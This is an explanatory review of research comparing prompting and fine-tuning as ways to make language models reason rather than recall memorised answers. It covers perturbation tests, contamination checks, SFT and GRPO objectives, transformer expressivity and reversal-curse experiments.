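# Prompting and fine-tuning compared as ways to make language models reason instead of recalling memorised answers

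## What memorising means, and the two kinds of remedy

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. That writing includes many problems with their solutions. A model can therefore give a correct answer because it has learned how to solve that kind of problem, because it has stored that particular answer, or because a superficial feature of the question points to it. The answer looks the same in all three cases. Developers who want a model to work problems out can use two kinds of remedy. Prompting changes what the model reads, while fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further.

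A riddle from the 1970s shows what can go wrong when a model recalls a memorised answer. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2025 researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and their collaborators rewrote the riddle to state that the boy's father was the surgeon, which left no puzzle to solve. Some commercial models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

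In research on reasoning, *memorisation* means solving a problem by recalling an answer or a solution pattern from training, and the sign of it is that the model fails when the problem is changed slightly. *Shortcut reasoning* means reaching an answer from a surface cue or by skipping steps that the problem needs. A model that looks for a trick in anything worded like a riddle is taking a shortcut, even if that riddle wasn't in its training data. *Generalisation* means solving problems that differ, slightly or greatly, from those in the training data or the prompt. For a model trained on logic puzzles about three people, new three-person puzzles are *in-distribution* (the same kind of problem), and puzzles about eight people are *out-of-distribution*.

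Researchers concerned with privacy and copyright use the word memorisation more narrowly. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) survey those uses in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. Verbatim memorisation is word-for-word reproduction of training text, and approximate memorisation is a close paraphrase of it. Counterfactual memorisation is the change in a model's predictions caused by training on one particular example. This last definition is the closest to cause and effect, but it requires a second model trained without the example. Training one takes so much computation that researchers leave out whole blocks of data instead. None of the three definitions quite fits the surgeon riddle, where a model can give the old solution in entirely new wording. Xiong and colleagues list separating useful generalisation from memorisation as an open question in the field.

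It is hard to tell from overall accuracy alone whether a model is reasoning or recalling. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and wrote a matching version of each with the trick removed. They gave both sets to 100 people and to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all with extended reasoning switched off. Overall, the models scored 67.9% and the people 65.8%. But the models did better on the genuine riddles (84.9%, against 50.5% for people), and the people did better on the altered ones (80.5%, against 50.7% for models).

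Reading the model's working does not settle the matter either. Many models write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer, but these steps may not record how they reached the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay of July 2026, collects reasons for doubt. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by open models had minimal effect on the final answer. A New York University group found that even chains consisting only of dots could be useful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the best-known negative results, from a team at Apple, as a quirk of models now obsolete. The open mathematical problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026 is strong evidence for his side, because the model could not have recalled an answer that nobody had found. Critics such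 as Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University still suspect that models stitch together remembered patterns of argument. It is therefore more useful to ask which of a model's correct answers depend on recall, and answering that requires a test that separates recall from reasoning.

### Altered problems and the memorisation score

A *perturbation test* does this by changing a known problem slightly and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should. For example, in one puzzle everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights, so Anna must be the knight and Ben the knave. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, then Ben must be the knight and Anna the knave. A solver who works through the statements needs about the same effort for both versions, but one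 who repeats the memorised first answer gets both people wrong in the second.

Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on these puzzles and built a generator that makes such changes automatically (*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, 2024). It replaces all or part of one statement, then solves the new puzzle to make sure the answer is different. The altered puzzle must also be about as hard as the original and solvable by the same principle, since otherwise a model might fail only because the new puzzle is harder. The generator can also change only the wording, for instance by using uncommon names or reordering the statements. A model that fails after a change of wording depends on the surface of the text, while one that copes with new wording but fails when the logic changes depends, more subtly, on the particular problem.

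Xie and colleagues turn the idea into a number. *Accuracy* is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. The *consistency ratio* is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. Then

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 50 of those 90 after a small change. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its consistency ratio is 50/90, or about 0.56. The score is 0.90 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.40. This equals (90 − 50)/100, the share of all puzzles that the model solved in their original form but not after the change.

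A high score is evidence of memorisation, but a low score is ambiguous. A model that solves 95 of 100 puzzles and still solves 93 of those after they are slightly changed scores 0.02, and so does a model that solves 5 and still solves 3. The first is probably reasoning, while the second can hardly solve the puzzles. Xie and colleagues therefore read a low score as a sign of reasoning only where accuracy is high.

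Guessing alone can also produce a score above zero. A two-person puzzle has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random solves a quarter of the originals, then solves the altered versions of a quarter of those. Its score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, with no memory involved. With one altered version per puzzle, guessing cannot raise the score above 0.25. The worked example's score of 0.40 is well above that limit, but a score of 0.15 from a mediocre model means little. For a single puzzle the score is either 0 or 1, and it is undefined if the model failed the original, because there is no success to lose.

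The meaning of a failure depends on how the problem was altered. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Each variant keeps the structure of the reasoning but changes the answer, much as in the Anna and Ben example, so a model that gives the stock solution is recalling. Fascendini and colleagues changed problems that needed a search for a trick into ones that needed only a plain reading. When models failed on these, 90.8% of their errors came from finding a trick where none existed. The models may have been recalling the original riddle, or the riddle-like form may have triggered a habit of looking for one.

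Expecting a trick is reasonable if nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be rational inference from surface features, but reply that the models still don't check whether the content calls for a trick. That seems right as far as it goes, though it means the models fail more from inattention to the question than from an inability to reason.

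An altered puzzle can also have more than one valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer for each item but found that some items had two. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday. "The horse is called Sunday" is then a silly but logically possible answer, and they counted it as correct in their main analysis. The gap between the original and altered riddles remained when they accepted only one answer for each item.

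### Contamination

*Contamination*, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, lies behind many of these failures. It inflates scores and is hard for outsiders to rule out, because the training data of commercial models is mostly secret. One way to check for it is to see whether a model can finish the test's own text. Fascendini and colleagues gave each of nine models the first 40% of the words of a riddle and told it to continue word for word. The two models with the best recall, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine completed the old riddle about the echo that speaks without a mouth.

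Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them, but this might be because stronger models do better at both. The better a model recalled a particular riddle's text, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. This result is more telling, because general ability would have made the model more likely to solve both versions.

Contamination and memorisation are different. Gemini 3.1 Pro had stored as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved 86% of the altered ones (about 91% in the study's statistical model), while Opus solved 35%. A model can have a text in memory without answering from it, so a remedy could work even on a model whose training data can no longer be cleaned.

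To work around contamination, test designers rephrase or translate the problems, use only problems published after the model's training data ends, or generate new ones from a template. Rephrasing is the weakest of these methods if the answer stays the same. Xie and colleagues review some of them.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The *prompt* is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It affects the current answer but doesn't change the weights.

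Prompting covers every remedy that works through this text or through the way one draws answers from the model. The simplest is an instruction, such as a warning that a familiar problem may contain a change. Another is to put worked examples before the question. Picking up a task or a set of facts from the prompt in this way is called *in-context learning*. One can also add information the problem needs or ask for a chain of thought. Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same question and keeping the most common one. It counts as prompting because the weights stay fixed, although the text may not change.

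*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model and, unlike prompting, it changes the weights. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, and training adjusts the weights to make each successive word of those answers more probable. The examples may contain only final answers or include the steps as well, and Xie and colleagues trained models both ways. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RL), the model produces many complete attempts, or *rollouts*. An automatic check, such as running a piece of code or comparing a number with the known result, marks each attempt right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. RL therefore doesn't need the good example answers that SFT does, only a reliable way to check the model's own answers.

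Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The comparison describes well where the information is, but it doesn't show which student understands the subject, since students can copy answers in an open-book exam and recite memorised ones in a closed-book exam.

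### Cases that blur the line

Some remedies, such as the "soft prompt", don't fit neatly into either family. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced it in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector. A soft prompt supplies vectors directly instead of text, and training on examples adjusts those vectors while the model itself stays unchanged. The resulting vectors replace a written prompt but don't correspond to any words. *Modeling Code* (2025) places the method between hand-written prompts and fine-tuning.

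*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much of the gain from RL such vectors can reproduce. The researchers took pairs of models, one from before RL and one from after. They collected answers from the RL-trained model, kept mainly those that passed a check, and trained 256 vectors so that the earlier model would give the same answers with its weights unchanged. The vectors recovered at least 90% of the gain in 22 of 23 settings in mathematics, coding and multi-step computer tasks. On one set of software repairs, the earlier model solved 24.9% of the tasks without the vectors and 45.7% with them, compared with 44.1% for the RL-trained model.

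These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues report the best score among the soft prompts they evaluated, and because the recovered share varies widely when the gain from RL is small (it is 200% in one setting). These problems are unlikely to explain the general result, however. It suggests that the earlier model's weights already held most of what it needed to perform better, but ordinary language did not bring it out. For one mathematics model, the vectors closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' word-by-word probabilities, while written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%. Soft prompts leave the weights unchanged, as prompting does, but they need training data and a training run, as fine-tuning does. Results from soft prompts do not carry over to prompts that a person can type.

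*Reasoning models* also blur the line between prompting and fine-tuning. Chain of thought became popular in 2022 as a prompting trick. Users showed a model some written-out reasoning, or just told it to think step by step, and its answers to simple logic and mathematics problems improved. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, as Quanta Magazine recounts, developers have trained models to do this without being asked, mostly through reinforcement learning. A prompt's success or failure on such a model therefore depends partly on that training. It also matters whether extended reasoning is on. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models with it off, and their figures may not hold with it on.

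### What a fair comparison needs

Many published comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning changed other things besides the method. Early ones often compared a very large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that concluded prompting generalised better after comparing GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with a model that has 350 million. When Mosbach and colleagues used the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, the two generalised about equally well. This result depends on their picking the version of each fine-tuned model that did best on the out-of-distribution test. When they picked by in-distribution accuracy instead, only the largest models still generalised well.

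A fair comparison must also use the same data for both methods and apply each one well. Ghosh and colleagues give both methods the same examples and compare each at its best settings. They note that some studies favourable to prompting had trained the fine-tuned model for only one pass through the data. Comparisons between SFT and RL have similar faults. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between those studies to differences in training length, the quality of the example answers and the strength of the starting model. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) uses a cleaner design, testing one small model on the same unseen questions either after fine-tuning or with 0, 16 or 400 training examples in its prompt.

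Computation is harder to equalise, because the two methods add it at different times. Fine-tuning adds it once, during training, while a long prompt adds it at every use. The 400 examples in the study of compass directions take up about 14,000 tokens (word-pieces), which the model must take into account for each question. Which method needs less computation overall therefore depends on how many questions follow. Ghosh and colleagues match the data but not the computation, which is reasonable for a study of learning, though a practical buyer would still have to work out which method costs less.

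Finally, the test must be one that a model cannot pass by recall. Altered problems and invented material both serve this purpose. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares the two methods on datasets whose facts are separate from anything in the models' earlier training. Ghosh and colleagues use artificial languages, which are strings of symbols that follow a made-up grammar, and check whether a model gives grammatical strings a higher probability than near misses. The choice of test can change the result. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better than in-context learning to a different kind of problem on a well-known English dataset, parts of which some models may have seen in training. On the artificial languages, the two methods did equally well.

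## Theory: how a prompt and a training run change what a model does

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. In symbols, that probability is

p(answer | problem, c; θ)

where c is whatever else the prompt contains, such as instructions or worked examples, and θ (theta) stands for the weights. Prompting changes c, and its effect lasts only as long as the added text is there. Fine-tuning changes θ, which the model then uses for every later problem, including problems unlike any in the training data.

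A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A chain of thought can therefore change the final answer without changing the model's weights, θ, because the steps become part of the text before the answer.

Self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes a majority vote, changes neither the prompt c nor the weights θ. The vote helps only if the right answer is already the most likely one. If a model gives the memorised answer to an altered riddle 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, a vote over 101 samples would pick the memorised answer about 98% of the time.

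### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

SFT adjusts the weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the standard form:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ) ]

Here x is a training problem, y is its example answer, yₜ is the token at position t in y, Σₜ is the sum over positions, and E is the average over the training set. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, while one given 0.9 adds about 0.11 and one given 1 adds nothing.

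The formula does not depend on how the model arrives at its prediction. Calculation, memory and a surface cue all lower the loss if they make the right tokens more probable. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small arithmetic task in which this matters. The model sees two numbers, a and b, and must decide whether a + b is at least 10. The shortcut is to ignore b and answer yes whenever a is at least 5. If both numbers are single digits, the shortcut is right for 75 of the 100 possible pairs. For 7 and 6, it gives the same answer as addition, so both lower the loss equally. The shortcut raises the loss only on pairs such as 7 and 1, where its answer is wrong.

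Example answers that include the working make a shortcut harder to learn, because a cue that gives away the final answer usually doesn't give away the steps. But a model can memorise the steps too, or learn to write plausible steps and still take the answer from the cue. To counter this, Cao and colleagues reduce the influence of examples that seem to encourage shortcuts, judging by how each example would change the model's weights.

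### What reinforcement learning rewards

RL raises the average reward of the model's rollouts, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL

Here y is a rollout, and r(x, y) is its reward, usually 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before RL. The constant β scales the penalty.

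Developers usually maximise a stand-in for J that gives steadier training. One widely used version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on each problem. As *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains, GRPO drops that network and compares several rollouts of the same problem with one another. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

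Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

If a problem has four rollouts and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4], or about 0.433. The correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four inside the root gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If the rollouts are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes only the penalty term.

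The advantages then enter the full objective, which *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) gives in essentially this form:

J_GRPO(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( wᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) ] − β · KL

|yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, so the inner sum is an average over its tokens. The ratio wᵢₜ is the probability that the current weights give to token t of that rollout, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. The ratio starts at 1. Raising it improves the objective when Aᵢ is positive, and lowering it does so when Aᵢ is negative. The clip function limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. With ε at 0.2, if a token in the correct rollout began with a probability of 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 does not improve the objective further.

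For the first small step, while the ratios are still close to 1, this amounts to SFT on the model's own rollouts, weighted by their advantages. Training raises the probability of the correct attempt with a weight of 1.73 and lowers the probability of each wrong one with a weight of 0.58.

*Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) points out that all tokens in a rollout share the same advantage. A rollout that recalls the answer and then invents a justification therefore gets full credit for every token. Suppose that in the example above, three rollouts reasoned through the problem but made a slip, while the fourth recalled the answer. Training would strengthen the recall and weaken the three attempts at reasoning, including their correct steps. The advantage for a correct rollout is also largest when most attempts fail. With two correct rollouts out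 of four, each would get only +1. This effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it among the method's biases.

Cao and colleagues claim, without testing it, that rewarding correct answers lets shortcuts persist. The formulas support this claim, because both SFT and RL with a final-answer check discourage a shortcut mainly through training problems where the shortcut fails. The choice of problems therefore matters at least as much as the choice of method.

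### An illustration with two routes

A toy model makes the difference between the remedies easier to see. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a model recalls a stored answer with probability q and otherwise computes one. Recall is always right on the familiar version of a problem and always wrong on an altered version. Computing succeeds with probability s on both. Then

accuracy on familiar problems = q + (1 − q)s

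accuracy on altered problems = (1 − q)s

| Situation | q (recalls) | s (computes correctly) | Familiar problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Training on familiar problems only | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Training on varied problems | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The warning makes the model less likely to recall an answer and more likely to reason. It more than triples accuracy on altered problems but lowers it by 20 points on familiar ones, where recall was working. Even a warning that reduced q to zero could not raise accuracy above 0.60, because it does not change s. (A prompt that asks for written steps might also raise s, as far as the weights allow.) Training can change both q and s, in either direction. The third row has the best score on familiar problems and by far the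 worst on altered ones, so a developer who tested only familiar problems would choose it.

The toy model also shows when training entrenches recall. Let f be the share of training problems on which recall fails. The average reward is then

R = (1 − f)q + (1 − q)s

R changes with q at the rate 1 − f − s, so raising q increases R whenever f is less than 1 − s. If a model computes correctly 60% of the time, training increases recall unless recall fails on more than 40% of the training problems. If the model computes correctly 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 10%. A weaker model therefore needs a larger share of altered problems in its training set before training reduces recall.

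Improving s raises R at the rate 1 − q. At q = 0.80 this rate is only 0.20, because the model seldom uses the computing route and so gains little reward from improving at it. At q = 0.30 the rate is 0.70. On this account, a prompt that discourages recall during training would make the training more effective.

Unlike the toy model, a real language model may mix the two routes by recalling a method and applying it to new numbers. The toy model also uses the same q for familiar and altered problems, as if the language model never detected the alteration. A language model that did detect it could recall answers to familiar problems and compute answers to altered ones, with no loss on either.

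### Why written steps add computing power

Whether a model can compute an answer depends partly on whether it is allowed to write anything before answering. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A transformer processes all positions in the text in parallel, but it doesn't get more layers when a problem needs more sequential steps.

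Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer that answers immediately and calculates with numbers of about log n bits can solve only problems in TC⁰.

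Many simple-looking tasks probably lie outside that class. One is to follow a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. A person does this by keeping track of where the ball is after each swap. A model that writes down the position after each swap can do the same, since each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such writing adds:

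- With a number of steps proportional to log n (about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens), the gain is slight at most. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem that it would help to solve.
- With a number proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. The cup task is of this kind.
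- With a number proportional to n² (about a million for the same input), it can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
- With any polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include drawing every conclusion from a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C".

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, and these tokens serve as the memory it otherwise lacks. To work out which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up all the earlier movements along the tape to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

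Much of the claimed advantage depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open in August 2026. Most specialists expect the two to differ, but such expectations can be wrong. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, an unrelated conjecture on which many other results depended, in October 2026. Some limits on transformers require no unproved conjecture, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites one for models with several layers.

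If the conjecture holds, a model that answers immediately cannot reliably compute the answers to sufficiently long versions of a task outside TC⁰. When it is right, it must have relied on memory, a cue or luck. The theory doesn't establish how long a version must be for this limit to affect a particular model, and a large model may manage every version that anyone would test.

Either a prompt or RL can get a model to write intermediate steps, and the evidence on where these steps help broadly fits the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, with further experiments on 14 models, that found gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. The effect was negligible or negative on common-sense and knowledge questions, which seldom need a long sequence of dependent steps.

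Merrill and Sabharwal show that weights exist that let a transformer make use of the intermediate steps, but they caution that training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses the harder question of when training does find such weights.

### How a model learns from examples in its prompt

There are two main accounts of how in-context learning works. The first is *task recognition*. On this view the model met a great many tasks in training, and the examples in the prompt help it infer which of them it now faces. Written as Bayesian inference, this is

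p(answer | problem, examples) = Σ over tasks of p(answer | problem, task) × p(task | examples)

The examples affect only the second factor, the model's estimate of which task it is doing. Training has already determined how well it does each task. If this account were complete, a prompt could only select among abilities the model already has.

The main objection is that models also learn tasks that are unlikely to have been in their training data. Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems, which require estimating a numerical rule from examples. Once the training problems were varied enough, the models no longer behaved as if they were inferring which training task applied. A defender of the first account can reasonably reply that a model might recognise a broad family of tasks and then estimate the details from the examples, but this makes the first account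 similar to the second.

The second account holds that the model runs a learning algorithm while it reads. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed how a transformer could carry out gradient descent, the method by which training itself adjusts weights. Suppose that the examples are pairs of numbers (xⱼ, yⱼ), and that the task is to find a multiplier m so that y = m·x. Starting from m = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared errors gives m = η · Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, where η is the step size. The prediction for a new number x is then

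η · Σⱼ yⱼ · (xⱼ · x)

A transformer's attention mechanism can compute a sum of this form. It compares the current item with each earlier item (here xⱼ · x), multiplies each earlier item's content (here yⱼ) by the result, and adds up the products. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), or 6, which is correct. The model has in effect fitted a rule without changing its weights.

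This shows that transformers could learn in this way, but not that language models do. Later work, including a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, cautions against assuming that results from simplified settings carry over to larger models trained on natural text. Another difficulty is that the sum above is the same whatever the order of the examples, whereas language models can be very sensitive to that order.

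### The same examples in the prompt and in training

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested both ways of learning on one small task. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which can be plotted as a point on a square grid. A straight line divided the grid into two classes, which the researchers labelled with the made-up words "Baz" and "Rud". The model had to infer the line from labelled examples. The researchers used the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or for SFT, and then tested the model on all 10,000 pairs. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights.

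The model learned at similar speeds with both methods and reached similar accuracy on unseen pairs, but its errors differed. With examples in the prompt, it leaned towards judging which of the two numbers was larger, a comparison it had probably met often in training. When the true line lay at 30 degrees, the model's answers implied a steeper one, and at 60 degrees a shallower one. Both errors shifted the line towards 45 degrees, where the larger-number rule is exactly right, and the shift was smaller after SFT.

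The prompted model also used the order of the example labels as a shortcut. When the labels strictly alternated, it continued the alternation and gave every new pair the same label, whatever the numbers were, even if the prompt had explicitly labelled that pair otherwise. An eight-label pattern had little or no effect. Including examples in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns from their content.

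The researchers then compared the model's *internal representations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. The two methods produced similar representations in the early layers. By the middle layers, SFT had pushed the representations of all inputs into two opposite clusters, one for each label, erasing much of what distinguished one pair from another. With examples in the prompt, the representations stayed varied through all the layers. The collapse also appeared in Qwen3-8B. It was milder with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change.

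The collapse is better read as SFT discarding information that the training labels don't require than as memorisation, because the fine-tuned model did as well as the prompted one on unseen pairs. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this loss of information could explain why SFT sometimes generalises poorly to other kinds of problem, and they predict that it would hinder transfer to new tasks. Their evidence is a correlation, since they did not test whether preventing the collapse improves generalisation. They also conclude that their in-context learning results fit inference guided by expectations from earlier training better than literal gradient descent. The pull towards 45 degrees is good evidence for that, at least on this task.

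### From proofs and small models to large ones

Results about what a transformer can express assume ideal weights and concern the hardest inputs of each length. They also depend on details of the mathematical model. For example, if a transformer answers without intermediate steps and calculates with a fixed number of bits, however long its input, the problems it can solve shrink from TC⁰ to a smaller class that excludes even taking a majority vote. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is relating such results to the behaviour of trained models.

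Proofs about training need even stronger simplifications. Hou and colleagues prove that RL generalises to new kinds of problem in their setting, while SFT does so only for solution methods that are common enough in its examples. Their model has a single attention layer, already stores the correct link between each clue and its answer, and learns in one update. The proof uses the exact average reward for RL, so the model never has to find a correct answer by sampling. In practice, GRPO relies on sampling, and a group with no correct rollout gives the model no correct answer to learn from.

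Experiments on real models of modest size avoid some of these assumptions, but they don't show what happens at larger scale. Confavreux and colleagues repeated parts of their study on Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion weights and found the same biases. However, several newer and larger models needed more examples than Llama-3-8B to learn the task, and learned it less accurately.

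## Controlled experiments: the same information in the prompt or in the weights

Theory suggests that prompting and fine-tuning should generalise differently, but doesn't settle which does better on a given task. To find out, researchers give a model the same new information either as text in the prompt or as training data for SFT. The information is usually invented, and answering the test questions takes more than repeating it. The results conflict, but prompting has mostly done better when the model had to combine facts or reverse them, and fine-tuning when it had to learn a pattern from many examples.

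### The reversal curse

Suppose SFT has taught a model that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model can complete that sentence but often fails when asked who directed the film. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse* and published a set of invented celebrities to test for it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines success more carefully. If a model is trained on a fact of the form A R B, where R is a relation, it succeeds if it can predict A from B under the inverse relation, R⁻¹. The inverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of", so the relation has to change when the names are swapped. Simply swapping the terms makes some true statements false. A model trained on the fact that every dog is a mammal would be wrong to conclude that every mammal is a dog.

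The SFT loss, which scores each token given the earlier ones, helps to explain the curse. Sentences that begin with the name raise p(description | name), but nothing directly rewards p(name | description). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description)

But the model computes these probabilities from different pieces of text, and training does not necessarily make them consistent. The task is easier if the sentence is in the prompt, because the model can find the description there and copy the name next to it.

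*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods on the celebrities, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and 3,600 training examples. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, while for others the examples included both orders. The test gave the model the description of a name-first celebrity and checked which of four names it assigned the highest probability. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt and almost always wrong after plain fine-tuning.

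Random guessing among four names would score about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always preferred names it had practised predicting, whatever the description was. The test therefore measured this learned bias as well as the model's inability to reverse facts. A follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), reduced this problem by also training the model to write names drawn at random from the dataset. Reversal remained hard, so the bias does not fully explain the failure.

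### Nonsense facts

Lampinen and colleagues also built three datasets out of made-up words. One contains 100 comparisons, each repeated ten times with different opening phrases, and another contains 69 syllogisms. The third is a hierarchy based on 110 real categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, dogs become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model was given 2,200 short articles about this hierarchy.

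| Dataset and test | What the model is given | What it must work out | Prompt against plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp | Prompt ahead, by less than on the celebrities |
| Simple syllogisms | All glon are yomp; all troff are glon | All troff are yomp | Prompt well ahead |
| Hierarchy, reversals | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds | Prompt ahead, but fine-tuning above chance |
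| Hierarchy, syllogisms | Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony | Prompt ahead |
| Hierarchy, held-out categories | Only a category's parent | Everything that follows from it | Both poor |

The smaller gap on simple reversals may be due more to the nonsense words than to fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the information in the prompt fell considerably. Models seem to use a long prompt less well when it contains unfamiliar words.

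Fine-tuning also had some success on syllogisms, but this is weak evidence of reasoning. After training on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "all X include Z" simply because the words are related. When "all" is replaced by "some", the same association leads to an invalid conclusion. For example, some pets are dogs and some dogs are strays, but it doesn't follow that some pets are strays.

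Despite the reversal curse, plain fine-tuning beat chance on reversals in the hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other connections in the hierarchy explain this. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to conclude that eagles are birds. They had made guessing difficult by choosing wrong answers that were true of something else in the hierarchy.

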